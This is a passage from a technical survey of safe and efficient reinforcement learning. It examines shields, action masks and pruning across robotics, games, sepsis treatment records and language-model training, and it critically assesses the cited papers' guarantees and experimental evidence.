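1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state until there is little left to learn.
2. Test safe pairs with other starting states, to find out where each setting can serve as a backup.
3. Try settings outside the safe set. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where a backup is known to work, switch to that backup and record the trial as interrupted. If the trial finishes normally, add the setting to the safe set and go back to the first stage.

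When the program stops a trial of a setting, it records the state in which it did so. If the safe region later grows so that this state is no longer at the edge, the program may try the setting again. The agent can therefore lift a ban because it has learned more about its ability to recover, even without new evidence about the banned setting.

Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds a nearly optimal safe setting if the best setting never brings the robot to the edge of the largest safe region that the method can establish. This condition may fail because the best setting might swing the pole a long way before steadying it, and the program would then interrupt every trial. They also assume that the robot's dynamics and the reward and safety functions are smooth, that the program can monitor the state continuously, and that the designer supplies a safe setting to start from.

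In a test on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm, GoSafe tuned two numbers in the controller and had to keep both the arm and the pole within 90 degrees of their target positions. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 more to learn about backups, it began searching outside the known safe region. It had to interrupt most of these later trials, but the pole never fell, and GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better setting.

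A method that only discourages failures found a similar setting much faster, after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Whether GoSafe's extra trials are worthwhile depends on how much damage a failure does. The pendulum experiment used margins of about 1.7 standard deviations and measured the state 50 times a second, which did not meet the conditions of the proof. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the clean safety record, which is experimental evidence.

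### Learning the probabilities behind a shield

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea of a changing permitted set to shields. Their designer knows the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action, but not the probabilities. The agent can't jump to any state it likes to collect samples, as it could in some simulators, and has to start every episode from the same place. It therefore learns the probabilities and the task together:

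1. Use the transitions observed so far to estimate a range for each probability.
2. Compute a shield from these ranges.
3. Train the agent by Q-learning for 1,000 episodes while counting the transitions.
4. Return to the first step.

The shield permits an action if the agent can take it and then keep the probability of breaking the safety rule within the next 100 steps at or below 5 per cent. If no action meets this limit, the shield permits the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Like the Pac-Man shield, it doesn't limit the total risk of an episode.

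The shield still needs a rule for choosing a probability from each range. Suppose the risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield, which Brorholt and colleagues call robust, uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. Both shields would permit the action if more data narrowed the range to between 12 and 18 per cent, and both would block it if the range narrowed to between 22 and 28 per cent.

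The estimation method affects how quickly the ranges narrow. One method uses Hoeffding's inequality to set ranges that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true values. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and 90 per cent confidence overall, the agent must try an action about 2,000 times without an accident before the upper limit on its risk falls to 5 per cent. This assumes that the action can do harm only at the next step.

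Brorholt and colleagues mostly use a faster method, linearly updating intervals, which treats the designer's initial range as if it came from a small number of earlier tries. If the initial range goes up to 100 per cent and counts as 10 tries, the upper limit after N clean tries is 10/(10 + N). The limit falls to 5 per cent after 190 clean tries, but it has no statistical guarantee. A third method gives a single estimate for each probability, with no range to account for uncertainty.

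All three methods converge to the true probabilities if the agent observes every transition infinitely often, which a ban can prevent.

### The self-confirming shield

A cautious shield may block an action because the agent has found it dangerous, or because the agent has hardly tried it. In the second case, more data might lift the ban, but the ban stops the agent from collecting that data. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this may close off large parts of the environment, even if they are safe. They saw the method fail for this reason in practice.

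Suppose that in some state the agent has tried action A 1,000 times, with 80 accidents, and action B 10 times, with none. The true risk is 8 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. With linearly updating intervals, the upper limit on the risk is 90/1,010, or 8.9 per cent, for A and 10/20, or 50 per cent, for B. Neither action meets the 5 per cent limit, so the shield permits only actions whose upper limit is close to the lowest one, which here means only A. Further tries of A make its estimate more precise, but B's upper limit stays at 50 per cent because the agent can no longer try B, so the shield keeps forcing the agent to take the more dangerous action.

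Brorholt and colleagues address this problem by letting exploratory moves ignore the shield. At each step, with probability 0.05, the agent picks at random from all the actions, including forbidden ones. With two actions available, it tries B on 2.5 per cent of visits. After about 4,700 visits, B's upper limit will typically be within a percentage point of A's, and the next shield will permit B. Any forbidden action can become permitted again if the agent keeps visiting the state and the action proves safe enough.

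This undermines the protection a shield is supposed to give during training. About 99 per cent of 100-step episodes will contain at least one move that ignores the shield, and on such a move the agent is as likely to pick an action it knows to be deadly as one it knows little about. The method therefore suits tasks where accidents are harmful but repairable. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that exploration could favour actions with little data, which would avoid some pointless accidents.

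An optimistic shield mostly avoids permanently banning good actions because it permits each action until the evidence shows that it is too dangerous. A chance run of accidents could still lead it to ban a good action, and the agent then couldn't discover the error. A cautious shield can ban an action just because it lacks data. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter as training goes on, but they haven't tested this.

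### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. In the aircraft task, the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. In antlion, an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it. In sinkholes, several goals are scattered among holes. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that offers a higher reward but may lead to an accident. In gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

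The table shows how the final policies learned with the cautious shield depended on how often the program updated the shield. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the probability that an episode breaks the safety rule.

| Environment | Every 500 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
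| Sinkholes | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% | 5.12 / 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

With the standard interval of 1,000 episodes, the risk stayed below 5 per cent in every environment except aircraft. In most environments, the agents broke the rule during training about as often as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, even though they received a penalty for each violation.

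The rewards were much less stable. More frequent updates raised the reward in sinkholes by nearly half but severely reduced it in antlion. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that worked best everywhere. A likely reason is that each new shield depends on where the agent has been, so the timing of an update can determine which routes remain open. The first update also temporarily lowered the reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity, because the agent had to adapt to a different set of permitted actions.

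The most direct test of the trap compared exploration that ignored the shield with exploration restricted to permitted actions. Under the restriction, agents tended to stop trying anything new once the shield had accepted one route. This kept them from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, but made no significant difference in some others because the first route was good enough. Both kinds of exploration were tested with the same learning algorithm and type of shield, so the comparison is unusually clean evidence that an agent can lose reward by never trying forbidden actions.

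A version of the example with actions A and B occurred in the aircraft task. The agent found an imperfect route early on and gathered a lot of data about it. Alternatives with less data looked more dangerous, so the cautious shield kept the agent on its original route even where a safer one might have existed. As a result, cautious shields didn't always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. The other plane's random movements took a lot of data to learn, so the shield usually had to rely on its rule of permitting whatever looked least dangerous.

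The shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, also affects risk and reward. In crossroads, shields with horizons of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the higher-reward road, where its reward averaged 9.57 but it had an accident in 40.1 per cent of episodes. Shields with horizons of at least 100 steps kept it on the safe road, where its reward averaged 5.12 and it had no accidents. The higher-reward road breaks the 5 per cent limit, so the lower reward isn't a loss relative to the best safe policy. In gravity, increasing the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the risk from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

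All these experiments used a correct transition graph. If the graph includes a transition that never happens, more data can make up for the error, but it can't make up for a transition that the graph omits. For example, if the graph is missing a way of falling into a hole, the shield assigns that accident a probability of zero, however often it happens.

The method also assumes that the environment does not change. Suppose the agent has taken an action 10,000 times without an accident, and the action's risk then suddenly rises to 20 per cent. With linearly updating intervals, the old data would keep the estimated upper limit on the risk below 5 per cent for about another 3,270 tries, and the agent would have about 650 accidents in that time.

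### Other reasons to change a ban

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a shield for environments that do change. The agent can't observe parameters such as friction or gravity, which may differ from one episode to the next, so the program infers their effects from recent movements. It predicts the next state as

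$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions g_i are neural networks trained in advance, and the program chooses the coefficients b_i that best fit the recent transitions. When the ground becomes slippery, the coefficients change, and the shield may forbid a turn that it permitted before. When the grip returns, the shield can permit the turn again without the agent having to try it, because other actions also provide information about friction.

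The shield adds a safety margin based on the size of earlier prediction errors, a technique called conformal prediction. In the basic version, with 99 earlier errors and an accepted failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This margin is valid if the next error is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and an adaptive version adjusts it when conditions change. Kwon and colleagues report that the shield led to fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with, but they aim to limit the average rate of violations, not to prevent every one.

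The weak point is the set of functions learned in advance. If training covered different levels of friction but never a broken wheel, there may be no choice of coefficients that describes a robot with a broken wheel. The prediction errors will then grow and the margin should widen, but only after the robot has made some moves whose results were predicted badly. There is also no guarantee that every harmless action will eventually pass the test.

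Some designs change the permitted set without updating their estimates of risk. Jansen and colleagues, for example, propose temporarily lowering the threshold, which permits some previously forbidden actions but exposes the agent to more risk.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that looks ahead after training is over. If the agent's preferred policy could lead to an unsafe move within the next N steps, the program makes a temporary copy of the relevant Q-values. It updates the copy by simulating moves in a model of the environment with the shield active, then uses the updated values to pick the next move. This mainly changes which safe actions the agent prefers. The safety rule itself comes from the designer, who has to provide a model that includes every possible transition.

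In one test, Jin and colleagues blocked the route the agent had learned on a small grid. An unshielded agent hit the new obstacle. A simple shield that replaced dangerous moves with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent permanently stuck. With the predictive shield at N = 1, the agent found the new shortest route. Averaged over several starting points, its paths were about 6 per cent longer than necessary, because it still occasionally chose a safe action at random to avoid getting caught in loops.

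In a second test, a gate stayed closed until the third time step, and the shield forbade the agent to enter it before then. The ban was dynamic, but it depended on the clock and not on the agent's data. The agent with the predictive shield reached the goal four steps sooner than one retrained in the new environment, which took a 13-step detour. The simple shield did even better, because waiting at the gate happened to be the best plan. According to Jin and colleagues, dynamic model predictive shielding, which Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, also looks several steps ahead. It uses a tree search to find safe, rewarding plans when states and actions are continuous, but Jin and colleagues doubt that the search would remain practical for long plans or complex robots.

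The simple and predictive shields both prevent all violations if their safety models are right, but a cautious model can leave the agent with very little room. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of either of their test grids.

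## Pruning for faster learning: experiments in games, medicine and language models

Designers also forbid actions that aren't dangerous, because an agent with many options can spend most of its training on useless ones. The taxi that could drop its passenger only at the destination was a small example. Pruning can save much more training time in larger tasks, but checking whether the best policy needs any of the forbidden actions is also harder.

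### Surviving your own bombs

In Pommerman, four players on an 11 × 11 board use bombs to clear obstacles and kill each other. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or lay a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later and kills everyone its flames reach, including the player who laid it. A player has to lay bombs to win, but beginners often die when they lay them.

*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* calculates how often an agent that moves at random ends up in the flames of its own bomb. After laying a bomb, the agent has nine more moves with five choices each, which gives 5⁹ (about 1.95 million) equally likely sequences. A program counts the sequences that end in a given cell after t moves by adding the counts for that cell and its neighbours after t − 1 moves, with corrections for obstacles. From the corners of a typical starting board, about 40 per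 cent of the sequences end in the flames. From the middle of an empty board, 16 per cent do, and in the worst corridor only one of the 1.95 million sequences is safe.

An agent may need eight bombs to reach its opponents. If each bomb carries a 40 per cent risk of killing the agent, it survives all eight with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent. In the basic game, it must still win before it receives any reward.

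The researchers therefore added a module that simulates each action before the agent chooses. It counts the steps n that the agent would then need to reach a cell outside every bomb's range, and the steps m before the first bomb that threatens the agent explodes. The module permits the action only if m > n. For example, an agent four steps from safety may lay a bomb that explodes in ten steps, but may not walk into a dead end where a bomb will explode in three.

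This is static pruning if the state includes the whole board and every bomb's timer. According to the paper, the module never removes an optimal move if the agent can see the whole board and neither the bombs nor the opponents move. Real games don't meet these conditions. In team games each player sees only part of the board, and the module treats hidden cells as walls, so it may forbid placing a bomb when the only escape route is out of sight. It can also permit a fatal move, because an opponent may block the way out.

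The claim may be wrong for team games even when the conditions hold. A player who dies in the same explosion as the last opponent still wins for its team if its partner is alive. That sacrifice could be the best move, particularly when time is running out, but the module forbids it.

The unpruned agents played 400,000 games in five days and still failed to beat motionless opponents, while the pruned agents learned to win. Both used PPO and received small extra rewards for exploring, collecting items and destroying wood, and 0.5 for each kill.

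The pruned agents then faced SimpleAgent, a hand-written search program that comes with the game. Playing alone against three copies of it, the trained agent won 125 of 300 games, whereas an equally strong player would win about 75. Playing in pairs, the agents won 210 of 300. An agent that used an early version of the module and trained further against a series of opponents came second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition. So occasional mistakes in the bans didn't prevent strong play. But nobody knows how well a perfect player would do, so we can't tell from these results how many more games the agents would have won without those mistakes.

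### Actions that do nothing and actions that do the same thing

Masks in large video games mostly rule out actions that can't have any effect, such as attacking when no target is in range or using an ability that is still recharging. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) cites a finding that a mask cut training time for the game Honor of Kings from 80 hours to 65. A correct mask of this kind loses no reward, but someone has to write the rules by hand.

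In text-based games, where the player types commands, Zahavy and colleagues (2018) had a neural network learn the pruning rules instead. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the environment signals which actions to eliminate, and the network learns to predict this signal so the agent can skip those actions. If the network wrongly rules out a useful command and the agent never tries it again, the agent won't receive the signal that would correct the mistake.

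Zhong and colleagues' own method needs neither hand-written rules nor a signal from the game. It looks for actions that have nearly the same effect, keeps one of them and forbids the others. To compare actions a and b in state s, it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$M(s,a,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,b)}.$$

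This is zero if both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The method puts actions in one group if M is below a threshold ε for every pair, in both directions.

Computing M directly would be very difficult when each state is an image. Zhong and colleagues instead train a network to look at the states before and after a move and guess which action the agent took. Let q(a|s,s′) be the probability it gives to action a, and π(a|s) the probability with which the agent chose a in the first place. Then

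$$M(s,a,b)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[\ln\frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{\pi(a\mid s)}-\ln\frac{q(b\mid s,s')}{\pi(b\mid s)}\right].$$

By Bayes' rule, each fraction equals the probability of reaching s′ with that action divided by the overall probability of reaching s′. The overall probability cancels out. If a controller has two identical "right" buttons, the network can infer that the agent moved right but not which button it pressed, so the two fractions are equal and M is zero.

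The agent learns these groups without any reward, so it can use the same mask for several tasks in the same environment. It also tries the actions before forbidding them. This gives it evidence about what the actions do, not how much reward they earn, which is enough if the reward depends only on the state, as Zhong and colleagues assume. But suppose two engine settings move a robot to the same place and one uses twice as much fuel. Even if the reward penalizes fuel use, the method treats the settings as duplicates and may keep the wasteful one.

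Zhong and colleagues prove that merging a group changes the value of a policy by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where r_max is the largest reward. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the total difference between the next-state probabilities of two grouped actions to √(2ε). No state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so one substitution changes the value by at most γ√(2ε) × r_max/(1 − γ). Adding up the substitutions at all later steps contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

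This bound guarantees that removing exact duplicates is harmless, but it is little use for approximate ones. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 28 r_max, although no policy can be worth more than 10 r_max. The bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.006, but Zhong and colleagues recommend values between 0.05 and 0.5.

A threshold in that range can hide an important difference. Suppose one action opens a door 1 per cent of the time, another opens it 0.01 per cent of the time, and both otherwise do nothing. The two divergences are 0.036 and 0.009, so with ε = 0.05 the method puts the actions in one group and keeps an arbitrary member. If it keeps the second action, the agent will need on average 100 times as many attempts to open the door.

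Zhong and colleagues first tested pruning in a grid of four rooms, where the agent had to reach a goal within 100 steps and had up to 32 copies of the action "right". As they added copies, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, learned more slowly or failed, while the pruned agent still learned quickly. Pruning also helped in a maze where the agent could switch each of up to eight motors on or off, which gave it as many as 256 actions, many with similar effects. It helped again in a set of tasks where the agent could pick up an object only if the object was directly in front of it, so the useless actions varied from state to state. Masks that the agent learned in one of these mazes also worked when it had to find a different object there.

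These learning curves, from five runs per setting, are good evidence that redundant actions slow learning. In the four rooms, the extra actions were exact copies, so a correct mask couldn't remove the best policy, and the test couldn't measure the loss from merging actions that only look alike.

### Treatments for sepsis

A medical ban is harder to check because nobody knows the best treatment for every patient. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* deals with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data cover 20,912 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and in 4,917 of them the patient died within 90 days. Every four hours, the doctors chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 possible treatments.

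The learner's main reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise. This is the right goal, but the reward comes only at the end. Changes in the patient's lactate level and organ failure score are available much sooner, but they don't always predict survival. The researchers use these early signals to shorten the list of treatments, then use survival alone to choose among the rest.

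To shorten the list, the program estimates separate Q-values for survival and for each early signal. It draws random weights, adds up the weighted values and picks a treatment with a softmax rule. It repeats this at least 75 times and keeps every treatment it picks at least once. A treatment can therefore stay on the list if it looks good under some plausible weighting, even if it looks poor under others. Luck also plays a part, since a treatment with a 1 per cent chance of being picked in each draw has a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁵) of staying on the list after 75 draws.

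A parameter β controls how strongly the softmax weights high values, so a higher β means stricter pruning. The table shows how often the treatment the doctors chose was still on the list. The last column shows the share of these treatments that a random list of the same average length would keep.

| β | Average number of treatments left | Doctors' choices kept | Kept by a random list |
|---|---|---|---|
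| 20 | 19.7 | 94.7% | 78.8% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83.3% | 46.4% |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49.4% | 16.4% |

The lists keep the doctors' choices clearly more often than random lists would. Comparing them with a list of the most common treatments would be a harder test, since doctors may use a few treatments much more than the rest. The pruning mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as a little fluid with a large dose of the blood-pressure drug.

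Even mild pruning would often exclude at least one of the doctors' choices during a patient's stay. The records cover about 72 hours, or 18 decisions. If each choice independently had a 5.3 per cent chance of being excluded, all 18 would be allowed in only 38 per cent of stays. With β = 40, that would fall to 4 per cent. Exclusions probably cluster in unusual cases, so the true percentages may be higher.

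None of this shows how many of the bans were wrong. Suppose that for some kind of patient, doctors choose treatment A 90 per cent of the time and treatment B 10 per cent of the time, but B is better. Dropping B from the list keeps 90 per cent of the doctors' choices but excludes the best treatment for these patients, while dropping A keeps only 10 per cent of their choices but leaves the best treatment available. Doctors may also know things about a patient that aren't in the records, so the right treatment for that patient can look wrong in the data. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best policy, and that treatment guidelines have changed since 2012.

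Here the learner uses only existing records, which still include patients who received the forbidden treatments, so a ban doesn't reduce the evidence available. The researchers can repeat the calculation with a lower β. A mistaken ban would harm patients only if doctors followed the resulting recommendations.

In two simulations, a lunar lander and a simplified model of patients with sepsis, the same method achieved higher returns than Q-learning that used only the final reward. When the researchers instead added the early signals to the reward of an ordinary Q-learning agent, its performance depended on how heavily they weighted those signals. In the patient simulation, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced the average return from 2 to −8, while the pruned agents' returns stayed about the same across different weightings. With the right weights, ordinary Q-learning did about as well as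 the pruned agents, so the main advantage of pruning was that the researchers didn't have to know the weights. The researchers compared only returns, although they could also have used the patient simulation to measure how often pruning removed the best treatment.

### Hard masks and soft penalties

A hard mask gives an action zero probability. A soft penalty makes the action less attractive but lets strong evidence outweigh the penalty. Suppose an agent that makes one choice loses λ times the KL divergence between its policy π and a reference policy π₀. Its best policy is then

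$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\lambda}},$$

where r(a) is the average reward for action a. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in 1,000 times, and that this action earns 1 while all others earn 0. With λ = 0.1, the best policy takes the action 96 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, it does so only 0.3 per cent of the time, so a strong penalty can work almost like a ban. But if π₀(a) is zero, π(a) is zero however large the reward.

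The sepsis study compares both approaches on the same records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses a soft penalty, lowering the estimated values of treatments that the doctors didn't choose. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses a hard mask, forbidding a treatment if the doctors' probability of choosing it, divided by the probability of their most likely choice, is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, BCQ would forbid treatment B in the example above, because 0.1/0.9 is about 0.11. The new method combines a soft penalty with its own hard mask.

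The table gives each method's best estimated value, with standard errors. The last column shows how many percentage points higher mortality was in the quarter of cases to which the method gave the lowest Q-values than in the quarter to which it gave the highest.

| Method | Estimated value | Difference in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 35 ± 21 | 23.6 |
| BCQ | 51 ± 22 | 14.8 |
| CQL with pruning | 66 ± 19 | 24.2 |

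On this scale the doctors' decisions score 51.9, which corresponds to a survival rate of 76 per cent. A score of 66 would mean 83 per cent. The difference between the pruned policy and the doctors is smaller than one standard error, so this isn't good evidence that the policy would save lives. The fairest test of the mask compares learners with the same soft penalty. Adding the strictest mask raised their score from 14 to 66, a difference of about two standard errors. The mask had almost no effect on the difference in mortality, which was 24.6 points without it.

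The scores are uncertain because nobody tried the policies on patients. The researchers estimated the scores from recorded stays, giving more weight to those in which the doctors' decisions matched the policy's. They assumed that the policy chooses its preferred treatment 99 per cent of the time and divides the other 1 per cent among the remaining 24 treatments. A matching decision therefore counts about 2,400 times as much as a mismatch, other things being equal. The pruned policy agreed with the doctors on only 22 per cent of decisions, so a few unusually well-matched stays could dominate its score. The method also favours policies that resemble the doctors', and strict pruning roughly doubled the agreement with them, which may account for part of the improvement.

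A hard mask is riskier when it depends on estimates that the agent is still learning. Suppose an agent has 20 actions and masks the five with the lowest estimates. If the estimates are still mostly noise, the best action has about a 25 per cent chance of being among the five. The agent may then never collect the data that would show the mask is wrong, as can happen with a cautious shield. A soft penalty would let the agent keep trying the best action occasionally.

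Even a random mask could do better in this situation. If it removed a new set of five actions on every visit, the best action would be available three-quarters of the time. An experiment that only compares a learned mask with no mask can't show how much of the benefit comes from removing the right actions and how much from having fewer. Adding a random mask of the same size, like the baseline in *Knowing What Not to Do*, would separate the two. Soft penalties have the opposite weakness of leaving fatal actions available.

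### Zero and nearly zero in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. The software that picks the token can then ban some tokens outright. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. With p = 0.9, the software keeps the first three and never picks the fourth.

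This pruning can be dynamic, because training changes the probabilities and a token pruned now may be kept later. Other masks are static, such as one that lets an agent use a calculator but never a search engine.

As with the agent at the staircase, a tiny probability can be as restrictive as a ban. If a solution requires ten tokens that the model picks with probability 0.01 each, the model will write it about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

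A test can miss even much more likely solutions. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a training run with a million attempts might produce 3,000 successes and reinforce them. Failure in a limited number of attempts therefore can't prove that the model can't find a solution. A researcher can calculate the probability of a particular solution directly from the model, but there may be many other ways to write a correct answer.

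### Learning which actions are enough

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, use the idea of pruning to explain what a language model gains from studying expert examples before reinforcement learning. This stage is called mid-training. They suppose that it reduces the full set of actions to a smaller set Z, which is the same in every state. The model's total loss on a task then has two parts:

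$$V^*-V^{\pi}=\left(V^*-V_Z\right)+\left(V_Z-V^{\pi}\right).$$

V* is the value of the best unrestricted policy, V_Z is the value of the best policy within Z, and V^π is the value of the policy the model learns. The first bracket is the pruning error, and the second is the error from incomplete learning within Z.

Removing actions can make the second part easier to reduce. For one classical planning method, Zhang and colleagues give a limit on the number of rounds that is proportional to the number of actions per state minus one. Cutting the actions per state from 100 to 10 lowers this limit by a factor of 11.

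Their main theorem concerns how many examples it takes to choose Z well. Let k be the size of the smallest set that loses at most ε on every task, and let N be the number of actions before pruning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the number of expert demonstrations is about

$$\frac{k\,\ln(N/\delta)}{\sigma},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average pruning error over all tasks is at most

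$$\varepsilon(1-\sigma)+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here σ is the share of tasks on which the chosen set may lose more than ε. The second term allows for losing everything on those tasks.

To prove this, call a set of k actions bad if it loses more than ε on at least a share σ of the tasks. A random task exposes a bad set with probability at least σ, so the set passes D independent tests with probability at most (1 − σ)^D ≤ e^(−σD). There are at most N^k sets of size k, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most N^k e^(−σD). The formula for the number of demonstrations makes this smaller than δ. The smallest good set always passes, so at least one set remains.

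The printed proof has the inequality for rejecting a set backwards, so it would reject sets that do well. The argument works once the inequality is reversed.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible actions and 100 are enough for every task. With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 122,000 demonstrations. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the average loss is then at most 1.1, out of a best possible value of 100. If the tasks required 1,000 actions instead of 100, the formula would give about 1.2 million demonstrations. This is why Zhang and colleagues prefer a small set of general skills to a large set of individual tokens.

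A low average can hide serious failures. In this example, the theorem allows the chosen set to be useless for up to 1 per cent of tasks. Those are likely to be tasks that need an unusual action, the kind that pruning is most likely to remove.

The procedure in the theorem is also very different from how language models learn. Testing a set of actions requires knowing the best value the set can achieve on each task. An expert demonstration shows only one solution, and a set that lacks one of its actions may still contain another solution that is just as good. Ordinary mid-training instead teaches the model to predict the expert's next token, which makes other tokens less likely but never gives them zero probability. In practice, then, the pruning is a soft preference, and later training can reverse it if the model still samples the neglected tokens.

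Zhang and colleagues used these ideas to design a training method for models that write computer code. Before each line, the model can continue directly or first write a short comment about what comes next. Training rewards comments that make the expert's code easier to predict and applies a small penalty for every comment. The model wrote comments before fewer than 40 per cent of lines with the standard penalty, and learned to write none when the penalty was four times as large.

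They compared this with ordinary mid-training on the same code, using three models. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four problem sets.

| Model | Before mid-training | Ordinary mid-training | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

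The models that trained with comments also improved faster during later reinforcement learning and reached higher scores. The method seems useful, though the gain was much smaller for the largest model. But the experiments don't measure the pruning error or compare the best policy under the restricted action set with the best policy overall. The comments may help because they make the code easier to predict, whether or not they reduce the number of effective actions.

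### Pruning to search more widely

In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove near-duplicate steps while a language model searches for solutions. In a written solution to a maths problem, for example, "add 3 to both sides" and "we now add three to each side" are different sequences of tokens but the same step. Go doesn't have this kind of duplication, because every legal move places a stone on a different point.

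The search builds a tree in which each node is the solution so far and each branch is a possible next step. After a set number of simulations, the program groups unfinished solutions that have similar representations inside the model. It switches off some nodes in each group and continues the search with the rest.

Suppose the model has proposed ten next steps, of which eight express the same idea and the other two express different ones. If the program divides 120 simulations evenly among the steps, it runs 96 on the first idea and 12 on each of the others. If it first removes seven of the eight duplicates, each idea gets 40. Pruning leaves fewer branches but gives each of the two rarer ideas more than three times as many simulations.

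Xia and colleagues trained models with and without this pruning, using the same number of simulations per problem. With pruning, training loss was slightly higher at first, but later fell faster and ended lower. The pruned version also scored consistently higher on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. The competition score is better evidence than the loss, because pruning changes the data used to calculate the loss. Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider exploration, which is plausible, but they don't report how many distinct ideas each version tried.

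These bans last only for the current search, so a mistaken ban doesn't permanently hide a solution. Within a search, however, the program may fail to distinguish steps that look alike but have different consequences. It represents each partial solution by an average over all its tokens, so in a long solution, replacing "x = 3" with "x = −3" may change the average very little. The program might then put both steps in the same group and switch off the correct one.
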